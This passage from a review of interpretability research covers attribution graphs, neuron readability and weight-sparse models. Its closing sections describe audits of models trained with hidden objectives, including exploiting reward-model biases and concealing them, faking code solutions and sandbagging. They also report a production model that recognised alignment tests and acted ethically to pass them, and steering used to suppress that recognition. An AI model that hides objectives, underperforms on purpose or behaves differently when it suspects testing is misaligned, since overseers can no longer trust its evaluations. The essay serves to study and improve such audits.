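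The swap shows that the model can use its representation of the state to choose the capital, but not how much the two-step path and the shortcuts each contributed to the original answer, since suppressing the Dallas features cuts off both.

The same two-step pattern appears in Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode reported that, on a similar prompt, the model activated Texas features and then "say Austin" features, again alongside shortcuts from Dallas to Austin.

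### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Using the attribution graph, Lindsey and colleagues traced them back to features for the sound at the end of "grab it". They had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

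The researchers suppressed both features and injected a "green" feature from another poem. They tried this at each position, and it changed the final word only at the line break. The planned word also affected the words before it. In a graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, and suppressing them made the model write a line that led up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the injected word 70% of the time.

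This is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can use a planned word to shape a line. It is less clear how often it does so, because Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The CLT may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment on Claude, so they have turned to smaller open models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) separates two requirements for planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that fit the later one.

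The simplest test is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Among five Qwen3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest always chose "a". Features for the coming noun were active before the model produced the article, and ablating them made "an" less likely. The effect was much weaker when the researchers prevented other features from responding, so the noun features affect the logit of "an" at least partly through those other features.

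On couplets, the same models showed forward planning but little backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for the first line's rhyme with those for another, and the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. To test whether the rest of the line had adapted, they removed its last word and had the model fill in the blank while still steering the model. It produced the new rhyme about as often after the original line as after the steered one, so the steered line's wording had not made the new rhyme more likely. Near the end of the second line, the models attended back to the end of the first to retrieve the rhyming sound.

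Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for a plan at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a rhyme word there mostly affected the next token. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but did not redirect the rhyme. Jacopin had no attribution graphs for the transcoders used and chose features by the words they promote, so the tests could have missed a plan.

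A second test avoided this problem with activation patching. Jacopin took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and copied the residual stream at every layer from one poem to the other at the line break after that word. The fourth line rhymed with the other poem's third line in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without patching. The activations at the line break differed between the two poems, so they contained some information about the rhyme, but Gemma hardly used it. Perhaps it could still attend to the rhyme word itself, as the Qwen3 models did.

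*Where's the Plan?* (2026) builds this distinction into its definitions. It counts a position where a probe can decode the coming rhyme as a causally active planning site only if replacing the activation there redirects the rhyme. With less demanding measures, such as how early in the line the rhyme starts to influence the predictions, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning even in the smallest models it tested. The null result in Gemma 2 2B shows that a model can write rhymes without a plan at the line break, but it doesn't refute the finding in Claude, because all three studies that compare or discuss model sizes leave open the possibility of stronger planning in larger models.

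### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for "36+59=" has parallel routes. In one, which estimates the size of the sum, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In another, which finds the last digit, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to features for sums ending in 5. Combining "near 92" with "ends in 5" gives 95.

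Ameisen and colleagues call the features for particular pairs of inputs, such as 6 and 9, lookup-table features, and they explain why the replacement model needs them. Information about the two numbers reaches the equals sign separately, so the input $p(a, b)$ to a feature there is a sum of one term for $a$ and one for $b$. It follows that

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

Suppose a feature adds one contribution from each number and is active when the total is positive. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together equal its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so it would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Detecting a sum therefore takes an intermediate step, which the lookup-table features provide.

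Interventions mostly supported the separation between the routes. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit route and left the size route mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, whereas the same reasoning would give 92, so the graph doesn't reliably predict the exact errors.

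The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 also activates outside arithmetic, for example when the model has to predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This change matches the mechanism that researchers had found on a very different prompt.

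They also asked the model for the sum in one word, and then asked how it got the answer. It described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for the sum showed the same parallel routes as before and no sign of this procedure. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote but learned to add by being trained to predict the right numbers, and nothing in training requires its explanation to match its method.

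The gap would remain even if some details of the graph were wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark's alternative account, in which models add by combining angles on a helix, is just as different from carrying the 1. But their account makes the lookup-table features less certain. The joint study warns that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure, because their training rewards accurate, sparse predictions but not preserving that structure. If the model uses a helix, a transcoder could break it into many separate entries that look like a table.

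### Where the graphs fail

These examples are successes, but Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs explained only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is the error terms, which influence other nodes but whose own causes the graph doesn't show. The replacement score measures the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes only through features. For one example prompt in the 18-layer model, it was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. In another example, a request for malicious code used scrambled capitals and misspellings, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

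The graphs also show only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers have to notice that the "can't answer" features are off. They found this by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but they have no general way to find important features that are missing from a graph.

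A more basic worry is that the replacement model may reach the same output as the original model by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. They diverged more in later layers, especially in size, and larger CLTs did worse. Within the graphs, the estimated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. A graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but a long chain of steps needs to be tested with its own interventions. The published interventions are fairly coarse, since they usually change whole groups of features at the layer where the effect is largest.

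### Replications on open models

Several groups have written their own versions of the method, and by August 2025 people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools. The graphs in the joint study generally made sense, though some parts were missing or uninterpretable. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, features for clause boundaries helped determine how the model read "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" could be the object of "changed" or the subject of the next clause. Altering these features changed how the model continued the sentence.

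CLTs generally gave higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, though the gap wasn't dramatic. More accurate output evidently doesn't guarantee a more complete graph. Extra training brought a GPT-2 replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, lowering the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but its replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Gains from new designs have also been modest. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), choosing the active features across all layers together, instead of layer by layer, raised the replacement score by 0.04.

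The interpretability company Goodfire ran a more direct check on a task with a known circuit. Its paper, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, applies a CLT with about 590,000 features to GPT-2 small and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". According to earlier work on this greater-than circuit, MLP neurons raise the logits of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier years.

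The CLT contained features that promote larger numbers, and finding them did not require the long series of experiments behind the original account. But several of the most influential features hardly depended on the starting year. One promoted endings above 60 almost regardless of the input, so it would support 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Others were very narrow, including one that contributed only when the starting year ended in 11. One feature promoted small numbers, which is wrong for this task, and another promoted even endings after odd starting years.

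The many narrow features could be special cases that together do what a few neurons do in the original account. They could also result from the sparsity penalty, which favours features that are active on few inputs. Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt, whereas the original study combined evidence from many, and this alone might explain some of the odd features. Goodfire also measured only each feature's direct contribution to the logits, which leaves out its effects through other features. The replication therefore supports using CLTs to find relevant features quickly, but not to recover a known algorithm in its original form.

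The joint study describes a graph as an execution trace. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. To find a general algorithm, researchers have to compare many graphs, and they still do most of that work by hand.

### Adding attention to the graph

Attribution graphs that freeze attention weights omit the most important step on some prompts. For "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the original graph connects the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". It doesn't explain why the model attended to that word, even though selecting which word to attend to is the main function of an induction head.

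Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. A head's score before softmax is a product of the residual streams at the query and key positions. If each stream is roughly a sum of SAE latents with values $z_i$ and directions $d_i$, then

$$\text{score} \approx \sum_i \sum_j z_i^{\text{query}}\, z_j^{\text{key}}\; d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j$$

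plus terms for biases and errors, where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The largest terms show which pairs of latents made the head attend to a position.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the latents for aunt and uncle names from the key side of 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When they also froze the attention of the other heads, fewer than half as many heads had to be changed, which suggests that self-repair had masked part of the effect.

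The method also showed how Claude 3.5 Haiku checks the statement that a banana is yellow. One set of attention heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one given. Replacing a "yellow" latent with a "red" one on the query side changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, apparently without computing the answer first. This fits Bertolazzi and colleagues' finding that models check sums separately from computing them.

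Kamath and colleagues replaced the CLT with SAEs at every layer to identify the heads behind each connection. They did this because a CLT connection can span many layers, and the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers spanned. But with SAEs, the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear, so the connections may apply only to inputs very close to the original prompt.

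Another approach replaces attention as well as the MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, which replaces a layer's attention heads with a large set of sparsely active units. Combined with transcoders in a two-layer model, Lorsa recovered an induction circuit, but the model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour. The research group OpenMOSS has since extended the idea to "complete replacement models". *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced that Neuronpedia could generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Its example graph, for the Dallas prompt, now includes attention nodes and lists the feature pairs that determine where each one attends.

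Replacing more of the model can also introduce more error. Kamath and colleagues had tried substitutes for attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until error terms dominated the graphs. With their own method, they studied a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. They showed that attention heads attend to the option marked by "correct answer" features, and that moving those features to another option changed the model's choice. But error terms still hid most of the computation that had identified 1945 as correct.

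## Whether single neurons can be read directly

SAEs and transcoders replace a model's own units with substitutes, and some of their failures come from the substitutes rather than the model. Researchers accepted this drawback because they thought the neurons themselves were unreadable. In late 2026, several groups challenged that belief.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

After researchers found polysemantic neurons in image models, the first large survey of a language model's neurons was also discouraging. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL and scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Cammarata, who started the project, recalls that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure, which required a correlation of 0.7, or about half the variance explained. Bricken and colleagues reported a median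 interpretability rating of 0 for neurons the same year.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists other reasons. Explanations of a neuron changed with the dataset researchers used to find the examples that activated it most strongly. Representations also seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

A low score in 2023 could mean that the neuron had no single meaning or that GPT-4 had failed to find it. Newer studies use better tools on newer models and a different scoring method, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in scores comes from the models themselves.

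### The evidence from image models

Cammarata helped produce the classic evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, he also now thinks the neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds to a V shape that both share.

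He also retrained the model with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original, but he rates 99% to 100% of them as easily interpretable in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller networks should instead have packed more unrelated things into each neuron.

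This is a good reason to stop citing InceptionV1 as evidence for superposition, but it is weaker evidence about language models, which have to store far more rare facts than an image classifier with 1,000 categories.

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) gives theoretical reasons to expect something similar in transformers. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors still expects superposition in the residual stream, where more compression is needed. In GPT-2 small, for example, 36,864 neurons write to the same 768 dimensions. The neurons could therefore be free of superposition even if the residual stream has it.

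### What counts as one job

Neurons in most recent models have two input vectors, $g$ and $u$. The activation is

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h)$$

where SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The first factor acts as a gate. When it is open, the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on $u \cdot h$. A negative activation adds the neuron's output vector with its sign reversed, so the two sides can do different things. Cammarata calls them poles and counts them separately. A neuron with one clear job on each side therefore counts as two clean poles, though someone who looked at the whole neuron might call it polysemantic.

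Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand about 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as related. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect new things related to what it already detects. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might list two unrelated jobs. The training history makes the connection credible here, but people can find a link between almost any two things. A useful control would be to mix real pairs of contexts with random pairs drawn from different neurons, and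 measure how often judges find a link in each kind without knowing which is which.

The threshold for weak activations matters too. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says including these activations mostly adds related topics. He treats the 90% figure as a rough indication and thinks little depends on the exact number.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) rely less on judgements of similarity in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper from Goodfire. They trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later ones use its output, then cluster these small circuits into "modes". Two texts about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest. One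 neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Clustering still needs a rule for how similar two circuits must be to share a mode, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### Removing the weak activations

If weak activations hardly matter, a description can ignore them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts, while one shared expert processes every token. The test works as follows:

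1. For each token and layer, rank the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts by the strength of their activations.
2. Keep the strongest 320 and set the other 92.2% to zero, leaving the shared expert untouched.
3. Measure how much worse the model predicts text.

The loss rose by 2.9%. If it started at 2, that is an increase of 0.058, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 6%.

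A small increase in average loss can hide severe damage on a few tokens. The same increase would result if the model became about 150 times less likely to predict the right token on just over 1% of tokens and were unaffected on the rest. Rare behaviours matter most to anyone looking for dangerous ones, so a small average increase isn't enough to justify ignoring weak activations in that search.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The post fixes the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and reports how many neurons each model has to keep. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose in every dense family (models without separate experts):

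| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Leaving out the shared expert also makes Goodfire's figure look better. When inneratom-ai included it, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

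Routing may also make neurons look cleaner. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the expert neurons seemed unusually selective because the router had already sorted the tokens. Neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm did the sorting. This might not apply to Goodfire's model, since its router depends much less on which token it receives.

These results weaken the sparsity claim but don't refute it. Keeping 12% of neurons is still fairly sparse, and a model could need 286,000 neurons for a token even if each were easy to describe. The re-test didn't cover neuron descriptions, but inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to check the 90% estimate.

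### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. They then tested whether a model that received only the description could do three things:

- **Predict.** Given a passage, a judge model decides whether the neuron activates. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulate.** A model estimates the neuron's activation token by token where it is strongly active, and the estimates replace the real values. This recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be restored.
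- **Write.** A model writes text meant to activate the neuron. Its texts produced stronger activations than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes the first test fairly easy. A judge told only that the Colorado neuron responds to American places would correctly reject most random passages and fail only on those about other American places, such as Utah or Kansas. Neurons that rarely activate are harder to test. Suppose a neuron activates in one passage out of 100, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't. Only about 16% of the passages the judge flags would activate the neuron.

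Simulation is more demanding, because the estimates have to be good enough for the rest of the model to use. If ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and 0.008 of that is restorable, the simulation would restore about 0.006. Passing the writing test is good evidence that a description captures something the neuron responds to strongly, because it would be hard to pass by luck. But a description could also pass if it covered only one of a neuron's two modes.

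Both tests work best on strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues also find that these account for most of a neuron's influence, with positive activations above the 97th percentile and negative ones below the 3rd. An exploratory post about Gemma 2 2B, *do we need sparsity afterall*, gives similar evidence. The model's neurons were active above a threshold on 10% to 25% of tokens, but those with a high product of activation and gradient showed more structured behavior.

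The choice of texts could matter as much as the threshold. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire's results rest on and proposes harder ones, including gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. An explanation should at least predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The objection about documents is fair, because explanations of neurons have changed with the dataset before.

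### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Shone and Dunlap look at a neuron's output. Its output vector $w$ is fixed, so the neuron adds a multiple of $w$ for every text that activates a given pole. A neuron that responds to unrelated texts may therefore have the same effect in all of them.

To interpret $w$, they use a tool called the J-lens, from an Anthropic paper of 2026. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains the calculation. Researchers nudge the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and record how the final layer changes. Averaging over many positions and prompts gives a matrix $J_\ell$, and multiplying by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the result into a score for each token:

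$$\text{token scores} = W_U\, J_\ell\, w$$

The highest-scoring tokens indicate what the neuron adds. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Its activation is negative in this case, so it adds $-w$. An automated description of the neuron's inputs didn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, which answers the objection that neurons in different layers can't be compared.

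The 1% isn't comparable to Cammarata's 2% to 4% because the criteria differ. The John neuron, for example, passes even though a password cracker and an apostle share little but a name. Some of what a neuron adds may also be a signal that later layers use but that doesn't promote any particular word, and token scores detect such signals poorly. Still, the result makes polysemantic inputs much less worrying for anyone studying a neuron's effect on the model's output.

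The work also matters because Shone and Dunlap did it in Anthropic's fellowship programme rather than at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in how people receive its findings. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks in open models. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They did about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors, which is encouraging because they need no labels or extra training.

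### Comparing neurons with other directions

A neuron's readability means little if a random direction in the same layer is just as readable. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue for such controls in general. The title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Because random networks can also yield plausible explanations, as happened with SAE labels, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against an explicit alternative.

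Evidence from image models is mixed on whether single neurons can be read directly. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of neurons looked as meaningful as single neurons. In 2017, Bau and colleagues found many fewer recognisable detectors after they rotated a layer at random, which suggests that single neurons are more meaningful than random combinations.

The sparsity that Goodfire measured is very unlikely to appear in arbitrary directions. After a random rotation, the coordinates of any activation vector are approximately Gaussian, however uneven the original numbers were. The largest 7.8% of Gaussian coordinates hold only about 38% of the squared length. Zeroing the rest would discard most of the vector, which would probably raise the loss by far more than 2.9%.

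This argument doesn't extend to the descriptions. A capable agent might describe a random direction fairly well too, because such a direction still responds to something, and its strongest examples may come from the few neurons with the largest weights in the mixture. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their study of circuits. The relevant measure is how far neurons exceed these baselines, not the raw percentages.

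Comparing neurons with random directions is also a weak test. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, a 2025 study of the old image model AlexNet, compared neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The most important components explained more of the network's behaviour than the most important neurons, and people found them easier to interpret. Cammarata would presumably attribute this result to the old architecture, but the comparison is worth repeating on a modern language model.

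### From readable neurons to whole computations

Even an accurate one-line description of every neuron would leave much of the computation unexplained. The account of indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small relies on 26 attention heads, which neuron descriptions don't cover. Researchers can also already describe many individual neurons, such as one for sums ending in 2, but they disagree about whether these neurons belong to one procedure or a set of separate rules.

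Facts pose a similar problem. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so parts of the fact could be read from individual neurons, but how those parts combine remains unexplained.

Some evidence suggests that single neurons can be read directly for narrow tasks. Researchers at Transluce showed in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. On a task like the Dallas prompt, small groups of neurons carried out steps such as finding a city's state, and steering those neurons changed the answer. These circuits use far fewer neurons than the 286,000 that Gemma 3 needs per token, because a circuit has to preserve only one behaviour rather than the whole prediction.

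Other researchers have been cautious about Cammarata's broader conclusion. According to the summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of what happens inside leading models is understood. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

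Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because one is the share of neurons with a recognisable role and the other is a guess at how much of the whole mechanism anyone can explain. The late 2026 results are a good reason to try neurons before training a dictionary, but researchers still need to test how the neurons work together.

### Training models with few connections

Another option is to train a model whose circuits are small from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero throughout training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In an ordinary transformer, even a neuron that is easy to describe may exchange information with thousands of others.

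They trained the models on Python code and tested them on simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many components as possible, replacing each one's activation with its average, while keeping the loss below a fixed target. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar overall loss.

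In the quotation-mark circuit, one early neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. Unlike a list of neuron descriptions, this explains every step, including the attention. Neuronpedia's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* lets anyone browse a model from the project.

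At a given model size, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Using larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, which rules out training a frontier model this way. They also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that changes in the sparse model's activations carry over to the ordinary one. Those results were preliminary, and such a link would have to pass the same tests as a transcoder, since the sparse model could reach the same answers through different computations.

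## What the tools have added to audits of production models

Before releasing a model, a developer can read its responses in thousands of test conversations. Also examining the model's activations takes more work, so it should reveal problems that the conversations don't. This is easiest to check in a model where researchers have planted a problem, because they know what the audit should find.

### An audit with a known answer

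In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and had teams of auditors look for it. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the model learned 52 false claims about biases in reward models, which developers use to score a language model's outputs during training. One claim was that reward models rate recipes more highly for including chocolate, even where it makes no sense. The model's objective was to exploit these supposed biases, and further training taught it to hide them.

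Four teams audited a model without knowing its objective. They could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report. Three teams found the objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

The training data was probably more revealing than it would be in a real case. The model had learned about the biases from synthetic documents that described them, so anyone who searched for the right words could find the answer stated almost explicitly. A model that learns a bad objective by accident may have no such documents in its data.

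Google DeepMind counts the extraction of this hidden goal among the successes of SAEs. But four teams are too few to show what SAEs contributed, because the teams combined several methods and a suspicious latent may lead an auditor to search for particular words. *Diff Mining* is a simpler way to get clues about this model. It needs the logits of another version of the model for comparison, but no dictionary of features. It uses the differences in logits to find the tokens that fine-tuning affected, and its list included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "AI". One of the 52 biases was about code in the programming language Kotlin.

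### Comparing tools on 56 models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that were each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to programming problems. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess, half of them with a stronger method. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

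The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which did not use activations. That tool had a second AI model write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The second- and third-best tools also worked only through prompts, and SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

The five tools that use activations helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

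SAEs did help in one case, a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With SAEs, latents for AI governance and regulation led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 when the second AI model wrote the opening words of the audited model's answers.

The agent caused some of the failures. For a model that faked solutions to programming problems, the SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent might make better use of such clues. The planted behaviours also came from narrow fine-tuning, which can leave obvious traces in activations, so these tools may find them more easily than misalignment that arises in ordinary training.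 The results are discouraging for SAEs, but they apply mainly to behaviour that the right prompt can bring out.

Prompts are less useful against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditors did not try SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too long. The researchers later applied existing SAEs to two sandbagging models and found latents that could be weak evidence of deliberate errors. However, they already knew which models were sandbagging, and they disagreed about how much SAEs would have helped during the game. Without access to the original models, the auditors would also have struggled to tell whether such latents were unusual.

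### Steering against test recognition

When a production model is audited, nobody knows the right answer in advance. In 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and measured a misalignment rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. The score was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave when it didn't suspect a test.

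Lindsey's team at Anthropic suppressed this recognition with a steering vector. Such a vector can come from a single pair of prompts, one of which suggests a test more than the other:

$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{ordinary}} \qquad\quad h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $h_{\text{test}}$ and $h_{\text{ordinary}}$ are the activations for the two prompts, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Subtracting the vector raised the measured misalignment rate to roughly 8%.

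This is the best example of internal access changing the result of a real audit. The alternative would be to write tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, which Google DeepMind expects to become very difficult. The 8% comes from alignment tests, which developers write to provoke bad behaviour, so it doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Steering only partly suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested, so the rate on these tests might have been higher without any recognition.

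The main difficulty is ruling out side effects. Subtracting a vector can make a model confused, careless or more willing to play a villain, any of which could raise the misalignment rate. In AuditBench, for example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3% as it followed false leads.

Random vectors of the same length are the obvious control. If they raised the rate from 0% to 5%, for example, suppressed recognition would explain at most about 3 of the 8 points. But a random vector may disturb the model less than a meaningful one, so researchers should also try vectors for unrelated concepts. They should check that the steered model still does ordinary tasks about as well as before, because a model that can no longer follow a scenario may choose a harmful action by mistake.

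Neither control rules out that the vector makes the model less ethical for reasons unrelated to tests. Researchers could check this by steering in situations where the model shows no sign of suspecting a test, or by using the same method on an older model that rarely recognises tests. If misbehaviour rises just as much in those cases, suppressed recognition can't explain the increase. Researchers also need evidence that steering reduced recognition. They can start by counting how often the model mentions being tested, but steering could stop the model from mentioning a test it still recognises.

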